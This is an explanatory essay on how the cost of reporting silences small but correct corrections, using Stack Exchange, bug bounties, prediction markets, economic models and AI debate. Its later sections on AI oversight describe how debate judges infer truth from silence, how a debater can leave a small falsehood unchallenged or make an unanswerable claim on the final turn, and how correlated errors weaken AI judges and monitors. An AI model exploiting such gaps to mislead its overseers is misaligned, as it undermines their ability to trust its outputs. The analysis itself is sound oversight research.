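# How the cost of reporting silences small but correct corrections in oversight systems

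## What is a participation threshold?

Many systems for catching errors work only if people report the errors they notice. Reporting takes effort and sometimes money, so some of these errors go unreported. The participation threshold is the size below which people don't report an error they notice.

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, users can propose edits to each other's posts. Suppose a new user finds a good answer with the wrong kind of dash in a line of code and tries to correct it. The software rejects the edit because a newcomer's edit must change at least six characters. The user could point out the error in a comment instead, but according to the help page *How do comments work?*, commenting on a stranger's post requires at least 50 reputation points on most of the network's sites. (Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, dropped this requirement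 in October 2025, as it announced in *A new look for comments* (2025).) The user has no points, so they leave the page without getting the dash corrected.

A user of the network's Raspberry Pi site ran into this dash and described it in *How did the editor get around the six character limit*. The user padded the edit with extra characters to reach six. The edit was rejected with a request not to pad, and an editor exempt from the limit made the fix. The limit counts characters, but the length of an error has little to do with the trouble it causes. In another thread, *Why should an edit be of at least 6 characters*, a user asked about an excellent answer whose code did not run because it had a double quotation mark where a single one belonged.

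A correction is a report that something is wrong, made to someone who can fix it or take it into account. A small correction is a true one whose benefit, taken alone, is slight, such as fixing one dash in a piece of code to save the next person who copies it a few minutes. A barrier is any rule or charge that makes reporting take more effort or money, such as a fee, a proof requirement or Stack Exchange's six-character minimum for edits. Errors below the participation threshold, called the silent range, go unreported even when the person who noticed them is certain. Thresholds differ from person to person. A Stack Exchange user with 2,000 reputation points can edit without the six-character limit, and may find the same dash worth ten seconds to fix.

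### Four places where people report errors

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), AI models argue against each other before a judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the aim as breaking a problem too complicated for people to judge into a manageable piece. A correction in a debate is one model's objection to a flaw in the other's argument, and the judge is the person who can take it into account.

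Crowd feedback is the combined judgement of many ordinary users who rate, edit or comment on what a website or an AI model has produced. Examples include suggested edits on Stack Exchange and thumbs-down ratings on a chatbot's answers.

Flagging means marking an item, often with a click and a reason from a short list, so that a moderator can decide what to do about it. The person who flags the item doesn't change it directly and may never hear what the moderator decided.

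A bug bounty is a programme in which a company or software project pays outside researchers for finding security flaws and reporting them privately. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google has run one since 2022 for the open-source software it releases. Other projects take reports through shared platforms such as HackerOne.

### The reporter's decision

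Someone who has noticed an error of size *s* can weigh four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the receiver accepts the report, *v(s)* what the reporter gains from correcting an error of that size, *L* what the reporter loses if the receiver rejects the report, and *c* the effort of making it. Reporting is worthwhile only if

p·v(s) − (1 − p)·L − c > 0.

The gain can be money, reputation points or the satisfaction of a better page, and it normally grows with the size of the error. The reporter spends the effort *c* whether or not the correction is accepted, but incurs the loss *L* only if it is rejected.

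The numbers in this example are invented. The size of an error is the harm, in dollars, that it will do if nobody fixes it, and the reporter's own gain is a tenth of that harm. The report takes 15 minutes, which the reporter values at $5, and a rejection means $4 in lost standing.

| Harm done by the error | Reporter's gain, v(s) | Net result if acceptance is certain (p = 1) | Net result if p = 0.8 |
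|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2 | −$3.00 | −$4.20 |
| $60 | $6 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| $80 | $8 | +$3.00 | +$0.60 |

The first row matters most because it shows that a reporter can know the error is real and that the receiver will agree, and still do better by staying silent. With *p* = 1, the term for rejection is zero and the sum is 2 − 5 = −3. Since *p* cannot be higher than 1, only a larger gain or a smaller effort could make reporting worthwhile.

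Setting the expression to zero gives the threshold, v(s) = (c + (1 − p)·L) / p. For the certain reporter, the threshold is a gain of $5, which corresponds to an error doing $50 of harm, and errors that do less harm fall in the silent range. At *p* = 0.8, the threshold rises to $72.50 of harm, so the $60 error gets a report in the certain reporter's column but not in the other.

The chance that a report will be accepted differs from the chance that it is right. A reporter may be certain of an error but doubt that the people who read the report will accept it. *Why I rarely file bug reports*, in Linux Pro Magazine, puts an outsider's chances of getting a bug fixed at "slim to remote" unless they report regularly and spend a good deal of time advocating for the bug. If *p* falls to 0.2 in the example above, the threshold rises to $410.

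A similar cut-off can be derived from economic theory. *Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2018) models a group whose members all want the right one of two options to be chosen. Each member privately receives one piece of evidence, a number between 0 and 1. A number near 0 is strong evidence for one option, a number near 1 is strong evidence for the other, and a number in the middle is weak evidence. Each member then decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to reveal the number to a moderator at a cost *c*. The moderator makes the choice based on the numbers revealed and on who stayed silent. A right choice is worth 1 to every member.

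They prove that whenever all members follow the same strategy and none can gain by departing from it, people reveal only evidence beyond some cut-off. As the group grows, the cut-off moves towards the extremes, because someone probably holds very strong evidence and one more moderate piece would hardly change the choice. The expected number of people who speak therefore stays bounded however large the group becomes. In a large group, the moderator almost always chooses correctly when one of the options is right, but only with a probability of about 1 − *c* when the other is, where *c* is the cost of reporting. With a cost of 0.1, the moderator is then wrong about one time in ten, even though the group's combined evidence identifies the right option almost perfectly.

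Everyone in this model wants the same outcome, and nobody lies or sends junk, so the silence comes from the cost of reporting and from each member's reliance on the others. The model fits small corrections only loosely. A member with a middling number has weak evidence about one big question, whereas the reader with the dash has excellent evidence about a tiny one. In both cases speaking would change little, and each person weighs that small effect against the cost. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* covers interested parties who disclose facts selectively to sway a decision-maker, which is closer to the position of two debaters. These parties also weigh the cost of a report against its effect on the decision, and they typically never reveal everything.

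### What a report can cost

Effort is only the plainest cost. The following examples come mostly from software, where organisations publish their rules.

- Time: some programs respond to a crash with a series of questions, and some demand a log-in as well. The developer who wrote *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's* (2007) would rather receive a flood of vague reports than lose most of them to users who cancel the form.
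- Money: Ethereum, a blockchain network, unlocks its bug report form only after the reporter has made a payment, and gives no refunds.
- Proof: Apple expects a working exploit, meaning code that carries out the attack, or a reliable demonstration of the flaw, together with numbered steps for reproducing it.
- Account or track record: Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires a Signal score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne, as it explains in Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. Signal is a researcher's average reputation per report, and since February 2026 newcomers without a score have had to contact the team through a chat workspace instead.
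- Quota: Apple limits how many new reports a researcher can have open at once. The security startup Bynario ran into the limit with a flaw that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).
- Risk to reputation: the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, warned that they would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting their time, in words that *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reproduces.

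Time, proof and a non-refundable fee all add to *c*, so they burden people who are right as much as people who are wrong. Ridicule for a bad report adds to *L*, as does a drop in the reporter's Signal score. *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* explains that this score drops when the receiver marks a report as spam or not applicable. A reporter with *p* = 1 can ignore both the ridicule and the lower score. But even reporters who are right can put their reputation at risk. The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026) says that in science, "pointing out others' mistakes risks backlash", and a backlash that comes regardless of the outcome is part of *c*.

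A quota charges no fee, but each report uses up a place that a later one might need. A researcher with one place left and two findings will presumably send the more serious one. Bynario's case shows that a quota can also stop a serious report. Apple has since begun reviewing the company's findings. It also said, in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, that researchers can "easily request an increase" to the limit, though making the request takes a little more effort.

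Organisations often combine several barriers. Code4rena, a platform where researchers look for flaws in blockchain software, requires a deposit of 25 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) with each bounty report, according to Code4rena's *Bounties*. It also requires a working demonstration and, unless a bounty's terms differ, accepts only issues of high or critical risk. This risk requirement excludes small corrections, however much the reporter is willing to pay. Code4rena returns the deposit if the report is valid, or if the software's owners agree with it but choose not to fix the problem. It keeps the deposit if the report is invalid or spam. Cantina, which runs similar bounties, refunds the deposit for ordinary rejected reports and keeps it only in specific cases, such as low-effort submissions. A researcher who makes an honest mistake therefore loses the deposit on Code4rena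 but gets it back on Cantina. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether deposits of this size keep spam out.

### Barriers and filters

A barrier acts before anyone sends a report, while a filter hides, sets aside or discards a report that the receiver already has. Node.js' score requirement is a barrier because it prevents newcomers from submitting the HackerOne form. Apple applies a filter to people who repeatedly send ineligible reports. It may stop processing their reports for 180 days, except for those that clearly demonstrate the flaw by specified technical means. Ethereum uses both, requiring a payment to reach the form and discarding, without reply, reports that lack a clear demonstration. Code4rena closes any finding that the software's owners have not answered within 14 days.

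A filtered report normally leaves a record, so an auditor can sample the discarded reports and count how many were right. When a barrier keeps reports from being submitted, the auditor has nothing to sample. The operator sees fewer reports but cannot tell from the number alone whether the missing ones were junk or small corrections.

A threshold that filters reports can eventually block them. People who send three reports and hear nothing will lower their estimate of *p*, which raises the threshold. They stop reporting, even though the rules for reporting haven't changed.

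### Why barriers exist

Reading a report takes the receiver's time, whether or not the report is any good. When a user asked why Stack Exchange edits must change at least six characters, the answer was that several other people have to review each suggestion, and very minor ones would waste their effort. The person who answered advised leaving a comment instead, so that someone with editing rights could make the change.

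Free reporting also invites spam, meaning reports sent in bulk or carelessly in the hope that some will earn a reward. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions. Markovic quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of these "are not valid". Node.js introduced its score requirement after receiving more than 30 reports between December and January, against a usual six or seven a month. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026. Its maintainers concluded that rewards give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

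The rule applies to spammers as well as careful readers. Suppose a bounty pays $400 for a valid report and reporting is free, so *c* and *L* are both zero. A report with a one in a hundred chance of being valid is worth $4 on average to its sender, and a thousand of them are worth $4,000. The receiver has to triage the reports, which means reading them and deciding which are valid and which matter. At ten minutes each, this takes about 167 hours and yields about ten real flaws.

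A $5 fee turns the spammer's average gain of $4 into a loss of $1, so the spam stops. But the reader who is certain about the $20 error would have to pay the same fee to gain $2, so they would stay silent even if the report took no time to write.

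## Why does a cost silence small corrections first, and when does that do harm?

For a person deciding alone, a fixed cost silences the smallest corrections first because they bring the least gain. When many people could speak up, each also has to consider how much one more report would change. People with good evidence about something important can then stay silent because they expect their report to change little.

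### One question and many informed people

The costly-reporting model of Osborne and colleagues explains how this happens. In the model, each group member decides whether to show a moderator their private evidence at a cost *c*. Of the two options, option 0 is right if the world is in state 0, and option 1 is right if it is in state 1. Each member's evidence is a number, called a signal, that tends to be low in state 0 and high in state 1. If members with high signals normally speak, each member's silence is slight evidence that the world is in state 0.

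Suppose a group has only one member, the two states are equally likely, and the signals are spread so that someone who draws 0.7 should be 70 percent sure of state 1. Suppose also that the moderator picks option 0 by default, on hearing nothing. A member who draws 0.3 has no reason to speak, because silence already produces the choice they favour. A member who draws a number *x* above one half can raise the chance of a right choice from 1 − *x* to *x* by speaking. Speaking is worthwhile if this gain, 2*x* − 1, exceeds the cost *c*. With *c* = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.525, so the cost suppresses only evidence that leaves the member between 50 and 52.5 percent sure of state 1.

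With 100 people in the group and everything else the same, a member is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when they are about 98.6 percent sure that the default is wrong. A member who is 98 percent sure therefore says nothing. Their report would matter only if the other 99 all stayed silent, which happens only about 6 percent of the time when option 1 is right, because somebody with stronger evidence has usually spoken.

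Making the group even larger doesn't produce more reports. Let *m* be the average number of people who speak when option 1 is right. In a large group each person has a tiny chance of speaking, so the chance that nobody does is about e^(−*m*). A member with nearly conclusive evidence changes the choice only if nobody else speaks, so speaking is worth about e^(−*m*) to them and costs *c*. The cut-off settles where this value equals the cost, which gives *m* = −ln *c*. For a cost of 0.05 this is about three reports, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. Hardly anyone speaks when the default is right, so the average over both states is about 1.5.

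The same balance limits accuracy. When option 1 is right, the moderator goes wrong if nobody speaks, which happens with probability *c*. At *c* = 0.05, the moderator is right 95 percent of the time, however many people are informed. If accuracy were 97 percent in a large group, one member's silence would hardly change it, so on average a member could add at most about three percentage points by speaking. That gain is worth 0.03 to the member, but speaking costs 0.05. Nobody would speak, so accuracy could not stay at 97 percent.

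Better evidence wouldn't raise the limit. Even if every member knew the right answer for certain, the comparable equilibrium would still give 1 − *c*, because each would be inclined to leave the job to someone else.

The limit depends on everyone facing some minimum cost. Osborne and colleagues point to a voting model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which people's costs vary and can be as low as zero. In that model a large group chooses correctly, because it contains enough people whose cost of taking part is close to zero. Osborne and colleagues conjecture that their own result would hold again if costs varied but had a positive minimum, with that minimum in place of *c*. If they are right, a flat fee can do harm that ordinary effort doesn't, because some people enjoy writing bug reports but everybody pays the fee.

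Experiments only partly support the idea that people in large groups leave the work to others. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game where volunteering has a cost, one volunteer is enough to earn a benefit for the whole group. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that a high cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups.

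The results of one field experiment depart further from the theory. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more comments, and offered every team member €0.90 if anyone agreed. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, where the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the money. People who thought a teammate would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, even though one volunteer was enough.

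A community that cares about its work would therefore probably produce more reports than the model predicts. The experiments weaken the part of the argument that depends on people relying on each other to report errors. But a fixed cost can still outweigh the slight gain from a small correction, and so silence it, even when only one person has noticed the error.

### Sharing the cost, or choosing a panel

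Osborne and colleagues describe two ways to overcome the limit. In one, silent members help cover the reporters' costs. Suppose reporting costs $5 and 20 people in a group of 100 report. Each reporter receives $4 and each of the 80 silent members pays $1, so the payments balance. If one more member had reported, that person would have received $3.95 instead of paying $1. This $4.95 difference offsets all but 5 cents of the cost of reporting.

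In general the scheme cuts the net cost from *c* to *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of members. This is the right cost for the group because a better choice benefits all *n* members, while the person deciding whether to speak counts only their own share. The members then get the best average result any pattern of reporting could give them. Some evidence still goes unreported because it isn't worth even 5 cents. The scheme also needs somebody who can charge people for silence. A manager who sets salaries can do this, but it looks harder for a local council that wants to hear from residents.

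The other remedy is to choose a panel in advance. The moderator promises to follow the panel's evidence if every member reports, and to choose the option that looks worse if even one of them doesn't. With a large enough panel, a single member's silence almost guarantees a wrong choice, so all of them report despite the cost. The panel can stay the same size however large the group becomes. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out means choosing wrongly on purpose. An organisation could pay the panel to report instead. Singling people out is essential because, without payments between members, no rule that treats everyone alike, such as a quorum, improves on what a large group achieves unaided.

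Both remedies assume that everyone wants the same outcome. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that when rivals each want to sway the decision, the decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

### Meetings that moderates skip

Moderate people can also stay silent for reasons other than weak evidence. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models people who all know the facts but favour different policies. Each person decides whether to bear the cost of attending a meeting, which adopts a compromise between the attendees' favourite policies, such as the median. In equilibrium, few people attend, and most who do hold positions far from the compromise.

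*Understanding Participatory Democracy* (Osborne, 2000) illustrates this with a parents' meeting about homework. A parent who wants no homework expects the others to settle on 30 minutes a day, and knows that some of them favour 25 minutes and some 35. Attending would shift the result by at most 2.5 minutes. If five others instead want no homework and five want three hours, the result is 90 minutes without this parent and zero with them, so giving up the evening makes sense. A parent who favours 80 minutes could only move the result from 90 to 80, and may well stay at home.

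The parent who favours 80 minutes of homework has a reasonable opinion, but the expected result is already close to it. Similarly, someone who notices a misprint on a mostly accurate page already has nearly what they want. The cases differ in that a misprint has a right answer, while the proper amount of homework may not.

The original paper also overstated its result by claiming that the number of people attending in its main example is always even. Francesco De Sinopoli and Giovanna Iannantuoni found an equilibrium with an odd number, in which one participant's favourite policy is exactly the compromise, so that person is no extremist. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner accepted the point in their 2004 reply, *Meetings with Costly Participation* (revised 2005), but showed that every equilibrium of the example still has a stretch of moderate positions with no participants. When the number attending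 is odd, this stretch lies on one side of the compromise instead of around it.

Turner and Weninger (2004) tested the prediction in an empirical study, also titled *Meetings with costly participation*, of the clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Regulators there set a yearly catch limit after public meetings, and each firm may catch a share set by the quota it owns or rents. Firms that mainly own quota want a low limit, because scarcity raises the rental price of quota, while firms that mainly own boats and processing plants want a high one. Turner and Weninger scored each firm from −1 (owning only quota) to +1 (only boats and plants). Their data covered 19 meetings between 1990 and 1998 and all 87 firms, including the 60 that never attended.

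Firms near either end of the scale attended more than firms in the middle, but only in years when the catch limit was low enough to restrict fishing. In other years quota was worth little, so firms had no reason to fight over it. When the two researchers pooled all the years, the link lost statistical significance by the usual standard once they controlled for firm size and distance. The effect was large relative to the average firm's 1.2 percent chance of attending a given meeting. A shift of one standard deviation towards boats and plants added 1.1 percentage points to that chance, and the same shift towards quota added 0.5.

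Firms farther away attended less, which fits the idea that cost keeps people out. Larger firms attended more, but they may also know more about the state of the clam beds, and the data don't distinguish the effect of size from that of knowledge. The study is therefore good evidence that stakes and cost influence who comes to argue for an interest, but much weaker evidence about people who have noticed a problem that somebody should fix.

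### The silent range in a prediction market

We can calculate the exact width of the silent range in a prediction market. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so the share price estimates the event's probability. A trader corrects a wrong price by moving it towards the truth, and the expected profit is the reward for doing so.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which traders deal with an automated market maker instead of each other. Anyone may replace the current estimate with a new one, receiving the new estimate's score and paying the old one's, so they profit only by improving on it. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the trader's payoff under the logarithmic version as *b* × log(new probability / old probability), where both probabilities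 are for the outcome that occurred and the market's sponsor chooses *b*.

Let *p* now stand for the price, and let *q* be the probability that a trader believes to be right. Moving the price from *p* to *q* pays *b*·ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b*·ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The trader expects the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected gain is

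b·[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = b·KL(q, p).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the trader agrees with the price and grows as they disagree more. Moving the price short of *q* or past it would lower the trader's expected gain, so a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round moves the price all the way to their belief, as *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes.

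Now add a fixed fee *c* for each trade. Trading pays only if b·KL(q, p) is greater than *c*. For small gaps, KL(q, p) is close to (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the trader stays out whenever the gap between *q* and *p* is smaller than about

√(2p(1 − p)c/b).

With *b* = 100, a fee of $0.50 and a price of 0.5, the expression becomes √(2 × 0.25 × 0.5/100) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. This result is consistent with the exact gains.

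| Probability the trader believes | Expected gain before the fee | After a $0.50 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $0.02 | −$0.48 |
| 53% | $0.18 | −$0.32 |
| 55% | $0.50 | about zero |
| 60% | $2.01 | +$1.51 |

The gain grows with the square of the gap because a bigger gap lets the trader buy more shares and make more on each one. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55 means buying about 20 shares at an average price of 0.525, with an expected profit of 2.5 cents each. Moving it only to 0.51 means buying 4 shares, with an expected profit of half a cent each. With one fifth of the gap, the trader buys one fifth as many shares and makes one fifth as much on each, so the gain is one twenty-fifth as large.

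Narrowing the silent range is expensive for the same reason. Halving it to 2.5 points means cutting the fee to a quarter, or 12.5 cents. Reducing it to 1 point means a fee of 2 cents, which may be too low to deter the behaviour it was meant to stop. The sponsor could raise *b* instead, but halving the range this way means quadrupling *b*, which also quadruples the most the sponsor should expect to pay, from about $69 to $277 for a market that opens at 0.5. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes *b* as the price the sponsor pays per unit of information and argues that it should reflect how much the question matters.

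At extreme prices the range is narrower in percentage points but wide in proportion to the probability. With the same fee and the same *b*, a trader who thinks a 5 percent risk is really 7 percent would expect to gain 38 cents before the fee, which is too little to cover it, and so would leave the price alone. If the event is a serious accident and the trader is right, the risk of that accident is 40 percent higher than the market price implies.

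The square root also appears in the costly-reporting model. Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018), in *Supplement for Information aggregation with costly reporting*, solve an example with two members and equally likely states. In one family of equilibria, the unreported signals fill an interval of width 2√*c*, where *c* is the cost of reporting. At a cost of 0.04, the width is 0.4, and the interval covers two fifths of all possible signals. Cutting the cost to 0.01 halves the width to 0.2.

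The square root does not appear in every system. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) describes a market that adds random noise to its prices to protect traders' privacy, charges a fee so that nobody can profit by betting against the noise, and caps the size of each trade. With a cap of one share, a trader who sees a price of 0.49 and believes it should be 0.50 will buy if the fee is below one cent, so halving the fee halves the range of errors that go uncorrected. The square root appears when a larger error lets the reporter trade more units as well as earn more on each one.

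Some silent range is probably unavoidable. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a 1980 result by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that prices cannot be perfectly informative when information is costly to obtain. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it. The range could still be much smaller than 5 points, but a fee can hide an error larger than the range when knowledge is scattered. Suppose ten traders each hold an independent piece of evidence that would justify moving the price from 50 to 52 percent. Each would gain about 8 cents by trading, so none of them pays the 50-cent fee, and the price stays at 50 percent even though their combined evidence supports 69 percent. A single trader who held all of the evidence would expect to gain about $7.40 and would trade.

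### When small errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose an estimate is the sum of 400 entries, each wrong by 0.5. If the errors are independent and each is as likely to be too high as too low, most of them cancel, and the typical error in the total, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.5 × √400 = 10. If all 400 errors point the same way, the total is wrong by 200.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If *n* errors each have size *s* and any two have correlation ρ, their typical total is s·√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

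| Correlation between any two errors | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 22 |
| 0.21 | 92 |
| 1 | 200 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any single pair of entries, yet it more than doubles the error in the total. The figure of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models judging other systems' output. The ten carried roughly as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the same arithmetic, any number of judges with this correlation would carry no more information than about five independent ones. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

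Other studies of language models find errors that don't cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

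Models' errors remain correlated when an overseer reads their internal activity instead of their answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares 15 models' written judgements with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes cut the share of false claims that both models in a pair wrongly accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written judgements (0.28 against 0.25). An overseer who dismisses each model's small mistakes because another model will err the other way is assuming that the models' errors are independent, which they aren't here.

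A cost can itself push the remaining errors in one direction. In the large groups that Osborne and colleagues describe, people speak only against the default, so nearly all the moderator's mistakes come from keeping it when it is wrong. With *c* = 0.05, the moderator would keep the default on about 50 of 1,000 such questions where it is wrong, but would hardly ever abandon it on another 1,000 where it is right. The total across these questions would therefore lean towards the default.

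Errors also cancel only when they are added together. Suppose 400 customers' bills are each wrong by 50 cents, half too high and half too low. The company's revenue comes out about right, but every customer still pays the wrong amount. Similarly, when readers lose minutes to a wrong dash in a line of code, a misprint elsewhere doesn't make up for the lost time.

Errors can also multiply. A mistake that inflates a figure by 1 percent at each of 100 steps makes the final figure 2.7 times its correct value. AI agents face a similar risk on long tasks, because each step builds on earlier results. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes how minor slips accumulate over many steps into outcomes that are different in kind and often unsafe. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked for failures in which an agent's own earlier mistakes led it to make more. It estimates the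 share of failures that resemble this pattern at about 20 percent on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. The figures are rough because people had to judge which steps counted as mistakes. But they suggest that the timing of a small correction can matter more than the size of the error, because an early correction also protects the steps that follow.

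An error that does little harm can be a symptom of something worse. A wrong dash may be one author's slip, or it may come from software that alters the dashes in all the code people paste into a page. Suppose an error does $20 of harm by itself, but one such error in fifty comes from a fault that will do $10,000 of harm. The expected value of a report is then $220. A reader who sees only the $20 will compare that with their cost of reporting. In the earlier example, where errors doing less than $50 of harm went unreported, this reader would stay silent.

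### When ignoring small errors is right

Corrections often take more time than they save. Suppose each of the 400 entries takes $1 worth of work to report, check and fix, and each error of 0.5 is worth 50 cents. If the errors are random and only the total matters, people would spend $400 to remove a total error of about $10. Even if all the errors pointed the same way, they would spend $400 to remove an error of $200. If one faulty formula produced all the errors, a single report that leads someone to the formula makes the other 399 unnecessary.

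In the costly-reporting model, forcing everyone in a large group to report can leave members worse off than letting them decide for themselves. If every member reported, at a cost of 0.05 each, the moderator would almost always be right and each member would end up with about 0.95. If members decide for themselves and the two states are equally likely, the moderator is right 97.5 percent of the time and almost nobody bears the cost, so the average member ends up with about 0.975. A panel of modest size does better than either, because it provides enough evidence for a nearly certain choice and spares everyone else the cost.

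An operator might therefore reasonably accept a silent range for errors that are independent, easy to live with and unlikely to be symptoms of a larger problem. But someone who finds a single 50-cent error usually cannot tell whether it is that kind of error. Comparing twenty of them would help, because if the directions were random, all twenty would point the same way only about once in 500,000 tries. If the participation threshold is above 50 cents, however, none of the twenty people who noticed an error reports it. Errors that were random last year can then start to share a common cause without changing the reports the operator receives.

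## How do the rules of AI debate treat a small flaw?

In an AI debate, each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the original rules don't penalize objections. Small flaws can still go unmentioned, because a debater has only a few turns and will use them for the points most likely to win.

### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* proposes a game in which two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a human judge decides who won. One model's win is the other's loss. The judge needs some instruction for choosing the winner, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing".

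In the proposal's example, two models debate where to go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. The omission is deliberate, because a person couldn't read every relevant argument. Each debater should follow the one line of argument that matters most, and a debater who switches to another line loses.

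Even without a fee, an objection therefore uses up a turn that the debater could have spent on the passport. It also takes some of the judge's attention, and a petty objection may make the debater less credible.

Judges draw conclusions from silence, too. In another game from the proposal, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If one of them lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to admitting that the claim is true. The judge can rely on this when the lie would decide the game. But a debater who notices a trivial falsehood may save the pixel for a more important claim, and the judge will then take the falsehood as true.

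In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), abramdemski asked an online forum how judges should decide. Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, advised assuming that debaters could have defended any statement that nobody challenged. But he acknowledged a similar limit. Even after training, silence would show only that neither debater thinks "they would win by a significant expected margin", and a small flaw wouldn't produce such a margin. abramdemski also pointed out that a debater who knows which turn is the last can make an indefensible statement there, because nobody can reply, and suggested ending debates at random.

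A tight limit can still help the judge. In the proposal's main experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, 74.4 percent when the debaters chose the six pixels, and 88.9 percent when the dishonest debater also had to commit to one false digit in advance. Picking the few most telling facts worked well for a question with ten possible answers, where the judge is either right or wrong.

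### What a small objection earns under three judging rules

Suppose two models debate whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. Model A says it can and gives a calculation. Model B says it can't and has noticed five flaws in the calculation, but it has three turns and can raise only one objection in each. The judge begins 60 percent confident in A's answer.

| Flaw in A's calculation | Fall in the judge's confidence | If the best overall case wins | If any proven error loses | If reward follows the judge's belief |
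|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the weight of the road surface | 12 points | Wins the debate | Wins the debate | 12 points |
| Uses the wrong grade of steel | 6 points | Adds nothing | Wins the debate | 6 points |
| Uses an outdated safety factor | 4 points | Adds nothing | Wins the debate | 4 points |
| Rounds a figure wrongly | 2 points | Adds nothing | Wins the debate | 2 points, but no turn is left |
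| Cites the wrong page of a manual | 1 point | Adds nothing | Wins the debate | 1 point, but no turn is left |

If the debater with the best overall case wins, the objection about the missing road surface is enough for B to win, because it lowers the judge's confidence in A's case to 48 percent. B gains nothing from the other four objections. If the judge had begun at 90 percent, all five together would have left A ahead at 65 percent, and B would have gained nothing from any of them. A small flaw affects the result only when the judge is within a point or two of changing sides. B can't know exactly where the judge stands, so it may add more objections in case they are needed, but it would choose the steel and the safety factor before the rounding error.

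If B instead earns a point for every point by which the judge's confidence falls, it uses its three turns on the three largest flaws and earns 22 points. It would earn two fewer if it used the third turn on the rounding error. Even with more turns, B might not raise the small flaws. If each objection also loses B three points by reducing its credibility, B still gains one point by raising the safety factor, but it loses one by raising the rounding error and two by raising the page number. B would then leave out both of these small flaws, however long the debate was.

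People have proposed similar rules. In the 2020 forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge state a probability that each answer is correct, and that each model's score be the probability for its own answer minus the probability for its opponent's. *AI safety via debate* considers a score between −1 and 1 for a different reason. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind may gamble on a misleading argument, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly.

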